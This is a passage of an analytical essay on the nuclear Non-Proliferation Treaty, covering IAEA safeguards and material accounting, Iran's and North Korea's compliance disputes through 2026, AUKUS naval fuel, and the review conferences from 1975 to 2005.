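| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
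| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, at Natanz only | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Reprocessing of spent fuel | None | 15 years |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Redesign to produce far less plutonium | Permanent |

The American government estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The negotiators did not settle whether Iran had a right to enrich. The text referred to its right to nuclear energy "under the relevant articles" of the treaty, which each side could interpret as it liked, and said that the measures set no precedent for other states. The superpowers had used the same kind of constructive ambiguity in 1967, but here the parties attached exact numbers and dates to the conduct they disagreed about in principle.

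Pandey argues that the deal nonetheless made Iranian enrichment normal, and the disclaimer was unlikely to stop neighbours from asking for the same. Critics in the United States objected that the main limits would expire, after which Iran could lawfully expand its programme. Supporters replied that without an agreement there would be no limits at all. Neither argument was tested, because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. At the 2026 review conference Iran accused Washington of trying to force it to abandon the fuel cycle entirely, which the 2015 agreement had not required.

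## Safeguards, non-compliance and withdrawal

The 2015 limits on Iran's nuclear program depended on accurate measurements by IAEA inspectors. The agency does similar work in nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state that is party to the treaty, under agreements that follow a model its board approved in 1971.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

Under the model agreement, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors check each plant against its design and choose where to take measurements. The operator keeps accounts of the material, and the government reports every receipt, shipment and loss to the agency. About once a year the operator counts all the material in the plant, and inspectors check a sample by weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending small amounts to a laboratory.

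Between inspections, cameras film the places where material could move, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors call the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, they can no longer rely on earlier measurements and have to measure again. Each year the director general tells the board what the agency could conclude about each state.

Nuclear material is easy to account for at a reactor, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gases, liquids and powders, and their accounts never balance exactly. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and the closing stock. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". It may come from measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, and the number alone doesn't show which.

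The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a remainder matters. This is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Some critics think the plutonium figure is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms.

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its long-delayed plant at Rokkasho to do, and that the measurement error is 1 per cent, the figure the IAEA's safeguards glossary expects for such plants. The standard deviation of the unaccounted-for material, which measures its typical random variation, is then 80 kilograms. Inspectors want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so they set the alarm 1.65 standard deviations above zero, at about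 132 kilograms. They also want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss, and for that the loss must lie another 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level:

3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, and 264 ÷ 8 = 33 significant quantities.

Inspectors would sometimes notice smaller losses. A loss of 132 kilograms would set off the alarm half the time. But a loss of 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb, would set it off about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than when nothing was missing.

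Monthly counts help, because each balance then covers only 667 kilograms and the detectable loss falls to about 22. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 per cent chance of at least one. To reduce that yearly chance to 5 per cent, inspectors must raise the threshold, which increases the detectable monthly loss to about 28 kilograms, still more than three significant quantities. Someone who took less than a kilogram each month would stay far below the detectable loss.

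The agency therefore does not rely on accounting alone. At large plants it also uses cameras, radiation detectors at the exits, instruments that track the level of liquid in the tanks, and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs. These measures make it harder to remove material unseen, but they do not make the accounting more exact. Anyone taking material would have to evade the surveillance and also keep the amount within the measurement error. That error is one reason critics such as Sokolski and Squassoni doubt that inspection can make national reprocessing plants safe.

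### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Material accounting cannot find a plant that nobody has declared. This weakness stems partly from a choice made in 1967, when the Soviets wanted Article III to refer to nuclear facilities or activities and the Americans wanted it to refer to material. According to the U.S. State Department's internal history, William Foster argued for material because it could be used to make bombs. The Soviet compromise of September 1967 emphasized material, but West Germany and Italy still complained that it covered facilities at all. Governments that worried about commercial secrets did not want inspectors to move around freely.

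Iraq was a party to the treaty and had a safeguards agreement. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although inspectors had access to it, and some historians argue that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein's government into a larger and more secret effort. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected fuel between visits. The outside world learned the scale of these efforts in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given inspectors the right to go almost anywhere.

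*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections and that the shock drove governments to strengthen the system. The first change was to the rule on new plants. States had normally needed to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires them to submit it as soon as they decide to build.

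In 1997 the board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and collect dust samples that may contain tiny particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but doing so was a political confrontation, and Baker notes that the protocol set a much lower bar for access.

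More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. Baker found no known major failure of basic safeguards combined with a protocol, whereas basic safeguards alone repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This favours the protocol, but Baker counts only a few serious attempts to cheat, and nobody can count those that went undetected. Signing a protocol is also voluntary, so states that want to hide something can decline.

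Many governments would like to close that gap by treating the protocol as part of what Article III requires. Brazil has refused most openly. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also has an industrial motive, and has screened its centrifuges from inspectors to protect the design. Egypt has objected to taking on new duties while Israel remains outside the treaty. Behind both countries' positions is the bargaining argument that the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in 1968 for a vague promise, and that consent to tougher inspection is one of the few things they can still withhold.

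Supporters of the protocol answer that Brazil's neighbours, not the nuclear powers, gain most from knowing that Brazil has no secret plant, whether or not Washington and Moscow disarm. They add that Article III already covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, and that the agency cannot verify all of it by looking only at what a state chooses to show. All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols too, although theirs let them exclude whatever they consider sensitive.

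The reply is persuasive on security but less so on the complaint about leverage, though refusing the protocol has not produced any disarmament. As a partial substitute for the protocol, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's plants through a joint agency. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept such an arrangement, for the time being, from buyers without a protocol.

### Naval fuel

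Inspection under Article III covers material in "peaceful" activities, and Article II forbids only explosives. Neither article covers a submarine reactor, which has a military use but does not explode. In the 1960s Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered ships, and the model agreement of 1971 accommodated them. Its paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, tell the agency how much material is involved, and return the material to inspection when that use ends.

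No state has used the exemption. Australia may be the first, under AUKUS, the partnership with Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Australia plans to buy American Virginia-class submarines in the 2030s and later build a new design with Britain. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. By outside estimates, each reactor holds several hundred kilograms, more than ten significant quantities.

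China argues that such a transfer breaches the treaty. The treaty's text gives that claim little support, since Article I concerns weapons and Article III's export rule covers only supplies "for peaceful purposes". The stronger objection is that the transfer would set a precedent. Inspectors cannot board a submarine on patrol, so they would lose sight of bomb-grade material for years, and a less trusted government could ask for the same arrangement. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine and has also opened talks with the agency.

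The three partners have offered terms to prevent misuse. Australia would receive the reactors as welded units that need no refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make the submarines' fuel itself. Australia also has an Additional Protocol, so inspectors can look elsewhere in the country for the plants it would need to turn the fuel into a weapon. These terms would make diversion by Australia very unlikely. Their value as a precedent depends on whether the board insists on equally strict terms from the next applicant, which might make its own fuel.

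### Iran's record up to the bombing

The IAEA's board of 35 governments can decide by vote whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it finds non-compliance, the agency's statute provides for a report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute does not define how serious a lapse must be to count as non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The quantities were tiny and the government co-operated, so the board expressed concern but did not find non-compliance. Iran's supporters see favouritism in such cases, although Iran's undeclared work was far larger and lasted much longer.

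In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. On 24 September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not send the case to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the protocol. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. It lifted the sanctions as part of the 2015 agreement.

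In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had run an organised effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003. The agency had found no credible sign of such work after 2009. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the next major investigation, into uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, to 2019. In February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 agreement, Iran again stopped applying the protocol and the rule on early design information.

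On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to co-operate fully over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes the finding as the apparent start of a serious escalation. The timing doesn't show that the vote caused the attack, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Iran accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of partiality.

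### The attacks and what inspectors can still see

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Grossi reminded the board of earlier resolutions by the agency's members, under which any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and international law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on such attacks. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judged that the strikes had seriously damaged international verification as well as Iran's programme.

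Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency on 2 July. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board asked it for regular reports on its uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors had to stop work a second time.

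Another opening came on 17 June 2026, when President Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. Under a final agreement, Iran was to decide what would happen to its enriched uranium, in part by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. These events appear in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of Grossi's report of 13 November. The table shows what inspectors knew by then.

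| Place or material | Last firm knowledge | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | Regular inspections | Inspected in September and October |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | June 2025, before the bombing | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025; never inspected | Exact location unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Estimate of 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Quantity and whereabouts unverified |
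| Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory | Undamaged in June 2025 | No access despite repeated notice |
| Workshops that make centrifuges | February 2021 | No access |

The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The Reuters dispatch *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published in the Straits Times, reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the material, but the agency could not send inspectors to check.

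The most awkward gap in inspections is the Isfahan enrichment plant. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, but the IAEA cannot say whether it contains nuclear material.

Because of these gaps, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had previously declared. The board noted this on 10 June 2026 in a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, which passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. As Tabnak's introduction points out, an inability to verify is not proof that Iran has moved material to a weapon. But after so long without inspection, a declaration from Iran would no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to measure everything again, and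 if they found a shortfall, Iran could blame the bombing, which might be the true cause.

Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspection impossible. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that conditions had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and in a letter of 3 November it cited Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear sites. The agency maintains that nothing permits a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

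Iran has a fair case for keeping inspectors out of the bombed buildings, where rubble and unexploded munitions are dangerous and a report on surviving stocks could help an enemy choose its next target. Its case is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left untouched. Of these, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr reactors since the renewed fighting, even though Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026. If inspection was possible there, danger alone doesn't explain Iran's refusal at the Tehran reactor. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that no technical reason prevented access even to the damaged plants.

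The IAEA board voted on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks did cause the dispute over access, but the board made its original finding of non-compliance the day before they began. Iran proposes to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic settlement.

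Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), they joined Iran in a statement that the decision had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In 2006 all five permanent members had supported sending the case to the Council. The procedure has not changed since, but it leads to penalties only when those five agree.

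### Leaving the treaty

A party that no longer wants inspection can leave the treaty, and its safeguards agreement normally lapses when its membership ends. North Korea, the only state to have tried to leave, did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years late. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated several occasions. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March.

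On 11 June 1993, one day before the three months' notice ended, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States. Under a deal the following year, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of pursuing uranium enrichment in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and on 10 January 2003 announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. By its reckoning, 89 days of the notice had run in 1993, so only one remained.

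Many lawyers reject this calculation. Article X requires a state to explain the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the events of 2003 differed from those of 1993, which suggests that North Korea had to give a new three months' notice. Even then, the notice period would have ended in April 2003. Others argue that a state cannot withdraw while in breach of its safeguards agreement, but Article X contains no such condition. The parties have left the question open partly because some hoped to bring North Korea back and did not want to recognise its withdrawal.

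The Security Council took no action on North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, and did not demand that the country reverse the decision until October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. North Korea had run its reactor and worked on its reprocessing plant while it was a party to the treaty, and then used both for weapons. The three months' notice required for withdrawal gives other governments little time to respond to a state that has already built most of what it needs for a weapon.

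Governments have since tried to make this route less attractive. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear goods from a state that leaves. Some non-aligned governments oppose any new conditions on withdrawal, which they regard as a sovereign right. Amending Article X is nearly impossible under the treaty's procedure, so the remedies depend on the Council and on individual sales contracts.

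Iran has often hinted that it might withdraw, as North Korea did. In January 2020 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said it would leave if European governments took its case to the Security Council. After the bombing began in June 2025, members of parliament prepared a bill to withdraw. Sanctions returned later that year, and the board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026. The conditions attached to Iran's earlier threats have largely been met, but it has not left. Iran promised retaliation before the September vote, but its mission's first response afterwards did not mention any.

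An Iranian withdrawal would be easier to justify than North Korea's was, because attacks on inspected plants by a nuclear-weapon state are plainly "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject. But the three months' notice would give Israel and the United States a reason to strike again, and Russia could not lawfully supply Bushehr unless Iran accepted a separate inspection agreement for the fuel. Iran already keeps inspectors away from its uranium by refusing access, and while it stays in the treaty it can still demand the rights of a member.

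## Review conferences from 1975 to 2010 and the permanent extension of 1995

A government that stays in the treaty, as Iran has, can press its complaints at a review conference. The parties have held one every five years since 1975. Four of the eight conferences up to 2010 ended with an agreed substantive text, and three ended without one. At the remaining conference, in 1995, the parties made the treaty permanent but could not agree on how well the nuclear-weapon states had kept to it.

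### How a conference works

In 1995 the parties made the five-year interval between review conferences a standing rule. The conferences take place in UN buildings, but they are not UN meetings. The parties set their own rules and pay the costs, according to the European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021).

Before each review conference, a preparatory committee of all the parties meets to choose officers and propose an agenda. Before 1995 it did little else. Since then it has normally met for two weeks in each of the three years before a conference, and governments have also used it to argue about substantive issues.

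The conference lasts four weeks. It opens with three to five days of speeches, many by foreign ministers, according to a guide by the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023). Delegates then divide into three main committees: one on disarmament and security guarantees, one on safeguards and nuclear-free regions, and one on peaceful uses. The 1975 conference had only two. The NPT Briefing Book's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) credits the United States with persuading other states to add a third, partly so that the Western, Eastern and non-aligned groups could chair one each. The non-aligned group nominated the president.

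Each committee tries to agree on a report, and the president combines the reports into one text. If a committee is deadlocked, the president can negotiate privately with the governments that matter most and present a new draft, often in the last few days. Some presidents have stayed neutral, while others have written the final text themselves and pressed governments to accept it.

By custom, one objection stops a text, but the rules allow a vote once all efforts at consensus have failed and 48 hours have passed, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. To pass, the text then needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and its supporters must make up more than half of the states taking part in the conference. No review conference has adopted a decision this way. Consensus means only that nobody formally objects, so a government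 can dislike much of a text and still let it through.

The non-nuclear states could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states, but they would gain little by doing so. Ebo and Prizeman, both of the UN's disarmament office, point out that nobody could carry out a disarmament text that the five had rejected. A weaker text that the five accept at least gives other governments something to hold them to. The custom of deciding by consensus also protects non-nuclear states, and several of them have used it to block a text.

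An outcome document cannot amend the treaty, and its promises are politically but not legally binding. If a government breaks one, others can criticize it but cannot impose a legal penalty. Lawyers dispute how far such documents help to interpret Article VI. The permanent extension, by contrast, is legally binding, because Article X gave the 1995 conference the power to decide it. Diplomats also reuse phrases from earlier documents as "agreed language" to avoid negotiating the same point twice, but this works less well than it used to. Ebo and Prizeman report that some states now reject much of the older disarmament language as out of date.

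The table lists the eight conferences.

| Year | President from | Result | Dispute that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sweden | Final declaration | Whether the American-Soviet arms limits of 1972 satisfied Article VI. The parties welcomed them but regretted that the arms race continued |
| 1980 | Iraq | No agreed text | Article VI, including the lack of a test ban |
| 1985 | Egypt | Final declaration | The test ban, with both positions written into the text |
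| 1990 | Peru | No agreed text | The test ban |
| 1995 | Sri Lanka | Permanent extension, two other decisions and a Middle East resolution, but no final declaration | The terms of extension, which the parties settled, and past progress on disarmament, which they did not |
| 2000 | Algeria | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | New disarmament promises, settled in private talks |
| 2005 | Brazil | Procedural report only | Whether earlier promises still counted, and how to treat Iran and the Middle East |
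| 2010 | Philippines | Final document with a 64-point plan | Disarmament deadlines, which the parties dropped, and a Middle East conference, which they promised |

### The test ban in 1985 and 1990

Non-aligned governments judged the nuclear-weapon states mainly by whether they would stop testing. A test ban was easier to check than "good faith", and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had held talks on one from 1977 to 1980. At the 1985 conference the non-aligned states wanted those talks to resume, while the United States and Britain argued that cuts in arsenals should come first.

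The non-aligned states could also threaten to demand a vote on their two draft resolutions, one for a moratorium on nuclear testing and one for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that everyone understood a vote would end any hope of a consensus declaration.

The president, Mohamed Shaker, the historian of the original negotiations, worked through small private consultations. In the resulting declaration, the conference, "except for certain States", regretted the lack of a test ban and called for talks to resume that year. The next passage gave the view of those unnamed states, which put deep and verifiable reductions first. In return, the non-aligned group dropped its call for a vote, and the conference printed the two draft resolutions outside the declaration. Iran and Iraq, then at war, settled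 a dispute over attacks on nuclear plants in a similar way, by attaching separate statements.

This device let every government join the consensus without changing its position, because they agreed only on a description of their dispute. The United States and Britain therefore promised nothing new, and the talks on a full test ban did not resume.

By the 1990 review conference, some non-aligned states would no longer accept a final declaration that only recorded disagreement. The decision on extending the treaty was five years away, and Mexico insisted on linking extension to a test ban. The United States refused. Mexico preferred no declaration to a weak one, showing that a non-nuclear state could also take that position, and the conference president's last-minute attempt to save the text failed.

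The failure of the 1990 conference did little visible damage to the treaty. South Africa joined in 1991 and France and China in 1992, and membership rose from 141 at the end of 1990 to 178 by the opening of the 1995 conference. This shows that the treaty can gain members after a failed conference, but the end of the Cold War explains much of the growth, so it is poor evidence that such failures are harmless.

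### The choices in 1995

The treaty's first term of twenty-five years, which Italy and West Germany had wanted instead of a permanent commitment, was ending. Article X allowed the parties to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for several fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all 178 parties, or at least 90. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) counted the positions that governments took in 116 opening speeches.

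| Option | What it would have meant | Support in the opening speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent extension | The treaty never expires | 78 states |
| One fixed term | By most legal opinion, the treaty ends with the term | Nigeria |
| Rolling terms | One term follows another, under conditions that varied between proposals | Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea and Thailand |
| A 25-year rollover | A new conference in 2020 with the same choices | Venezuela and Kenya |

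China would have accepted either permanent extension or rolling terms of at least twenty-five years. Seven Arab states opposed permanent extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty, and three other states simply opposed it. Most of the rest stated no preference.

The effect of a rolling extension depended on how each new term began. If a majority had to approve each one, the treaty would lapse without that approval, and the nuclear-weapon states would have to win over the others every twenty-five years. If terms began automatically, the treaty would continue unless a majority acted to end it. Indonesia at first wanted each renewal to depend on specific disarmament agreements. By late April, non-aligned ministers meeting in Bandung were discussing a much weaker version in which the terms followed almost automatically. They still could not agree, and Benin, with many other African states,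 led the opposition.

By 11 May, Canada had collected 111 signatures for a three-line text on permanent extension. Indonesia and thirteen other states sponsored rolling terms of twenty-five years, and Mexico, without cosponsors, proposed permanent extension with a list of disarmament recommendations. The conference never voted on these final proposals, so the 111 signatures are the closest measure of support for permanent extension. They comfortably exceeded the 90 that the treaty required.

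It is harder to know how freely governments had signed. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made permanent extension a major aim of their foreign policy, and sent ambassadors and trade representatives to capitals around the world. The Acronym Institute describes almost weekly approaches to Egypt and South Africa, and offers or threats over aid and trade. Mexico, in a currency crisis, depended on American help. Most non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect them from this pressure, while Western governments wanted an open vote so that governments would be accountable for their choices. Some non-aligned delegates suggested voting on whether the ballot should be secret, but the Western side refused.

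Pressure only partly explains the support for permanent extension. Many smaller states had no nuclear industry and cared little how long the treaty lasted, and others wanted it to be permanent for their own security. Ireland, Sweden and the Marshall Islands all supported permanent extension despite criticizing the nuclear powers.

### South Africa and the package

South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. After Nelson Mandela's election in 1994 it also joined the Non-Aligned Movement, so both sides had reason to listen to it. In January 1995 it was still arguing for a long rolling extension, but it could not persuade the rest of the movement, whose leaders had competing plans. It also had a nuclear export industry that a short or uncertain treaty would put at risk.

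In its opening speech, South Africa surprised many delegates by supporting permanent extension "in principle". It also proposed a stronger review process and a set of principles as a "yardstick" for judging how well the parties carried out the treaty. Breaking these principles would not end the treaty. In the second week, South Africa produced a list of 23 principles, which became the basis for private negotiations run by the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka.

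The package that emerged had three decisions.

Preparatory meetings would deal with substance, and review conferences would "look forward as well as back", in the words of the text reproduced in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, by assessing what governments had done and identifying what they should do next.

In the 1995 decision on principles and objectives, the parties promised to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996 and to conclude a treaty against producing fissile material for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal. Mexico wanted these states to stop testing at once, but France and China had the wording weakened to a promise of "utmost restraint".

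The 1995 conference decided that, "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty for its indefinite extension", the treaty would continue indefinitely. Governments that opposed permanence could let this wording pass without endorsing permanence, since they were only acknowledging that a majority supported it.

A separate resolution on the Middle East won the agreement of the Arab states, which had withheld it as a bloc. The resolution called on every state in the region to join the treaty and to work towards a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arab states wanted it to name Israel, but the United States prevented this. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the final version, which gave Arab governments grounds to hold those three responsible for carrying it out.

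The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows how quickly the decision passed on 11 May. Dhanapala observed that a majority existed, asked whether anyone objected to the three decisions, and heard no objections. The conference then adopted the resolution in the same way. Critics spoke only afterwards. Malaysia declared that the extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference" and said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria recorded that it could not support permanence, and Syria said it could not agree while Israel remained outside the treaty. The opponents had therefore conceded to the majority by letting the extension pass without a vote.

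Governments disagreed at once about what they had adopted. Thomas Graham, speaking for the United States, said the extension was legally binding and the other decisions only politically binding. Indonesia called all three equally important parts of a package, and Iran spoke of a "conditional indefinite extension". Graham was right about the law, because the extension decision emphasises the other two but doesn't make its own validity depend on them. Iran still had a point politically, as the Acronym Institute estimated that up to a third of the parties might have refused to go along without the other decisions. Supporters already had the majority they needed for the extension, but the promises let them adopt it without an open split.

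### Did the non-nuclear states give up their lever?

Malaysia told the conference that a permanent extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche", and Nigeria said it would remove the urgency from disarmament talks. Events before and after the decision support them, as its approach had evidently made the nuclear powers more careful. In the weeks before the conference, Britain said it would retire its last air-dropped nuclear bombs by 1998, Britain and France dropped their demand for an exception to the test ban, and all five nuclear-weapon states updated their assurances to non-nuclear states. China tested a weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension, having reportedly agreed to wait until the conference was over. A month later, France announced up to eight new tests.

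Defenders of the decision replied that the parties had obtained "permanence with accountability", a phrase some of the non-nuclear negotiators also used. They could add that a government that brought down the treaty to punish Washington or Moscow would also release its neighbours from their promises and endanger its own nuclear trade. The Acronym Institute observed that non-nuclear states both wanted and feared the power to end the treaty. That made the threat to end it hard to believe, as the weakness of the proposals for rolling extensions in 1995 suggests.

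Accountability had some early success. People around the world protested against the French tests, and in August 1995 France and the United States both backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, as promised, but only by bypassing the consensus rule of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where they had negotiated it. India blocked the text there, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

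The non-nuclear states did lose leverage when the treaty became permanent. They probably could not have ended it, but every twenty-five years the nuclear powers would have needed something from them by a fixed date. Their remaining sanction is to withhold agreement at a review conference, which a nuclear-weapon state can easily tolerate. The 1995 promises carried no penalty for breaking them, so their value depended on whether governments would keep renewing them.

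### The thirteen steps of 2000

The preparatory meetings of 1997 to 1999, the first attempt at a stronger review, produced no agreed recommendations on substance. The 1998 session broke down largely over the Middle East resolution. Days later India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and delegates at the 1999 session could not agree even on a comment about the tests.

The 2000 conference succeeded because a small group bargained directly with the five nuclear-weapon states. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) met them privately outside the UN building, then moved inside after a television crew happened upon the talks. According to the NPT Briefing Book, Britain and the United States accepted the coalition's text as it stood, and Russia and France followed. China disliked a paragraph on openness about arsenals but gave way. The deal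 was nearly complete when Indonesia joined the talks on behalf of the non-aligned states. The final document then almost failed over how to describe Iraq's record, and the conference finished a day late.

The thirteen steps set out the first programme for carrying out Article VI. The parties called for the test-ban treaty to enter into force early and for a halt to testing in the meantime. They wanted a fissile-material treaty within five years and further American and Russian reductions under START II and a future START III. They also asked the nuclear-weapon states to cut short-range nuclear weapons, lower the readiness of their nuclear forces and give nuclear weapons a smaller role in their policies.

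The best-known step is the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish "the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". In 1995 they had accepted elimination only as an "ultimate goal", which a government could take to mean a very distant goal. The new phrase dropped the word "ultimate", and the text listed general disarmament as a separate step. The undertaking still set no date and did not oblige anyone to begin negotiations on elimination.

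Much of the programme collapsed within two years. The parties had called for the United States and Russia to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in June 2002. Russia then abandoned START II, which had never entered into force. The two governments signed a shorter agreement in Moscow in 2002 that limited deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own. The Bush administration opposed ratifying the test-ban treaty, which the US Senate had rejected in 1999. No fissile-material talks began.

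### The failure of 2005

By 2005 the United States no longer accepted the thirteen steps as a standard for judging its conduct, and refused to reaffirm them. It wanted the conference to focus on Iran's hidden nuclear work and North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, so it resisted an agenda that would measure progress against the 2000 document.

Egypt insisted that the agenda recognise earlier commitments, particularly because these included the Middle East resolution, and a government that could drop the promises of 2000 might drop that one too. Iran objected to wording that might single it out. The delegates did not adopt an agenda until 11 May, in the second week, and the committees started work only in the third week. None of the three committees agreed on a report, and the final document recorded little more than who had attended and how they had organised the meeting.

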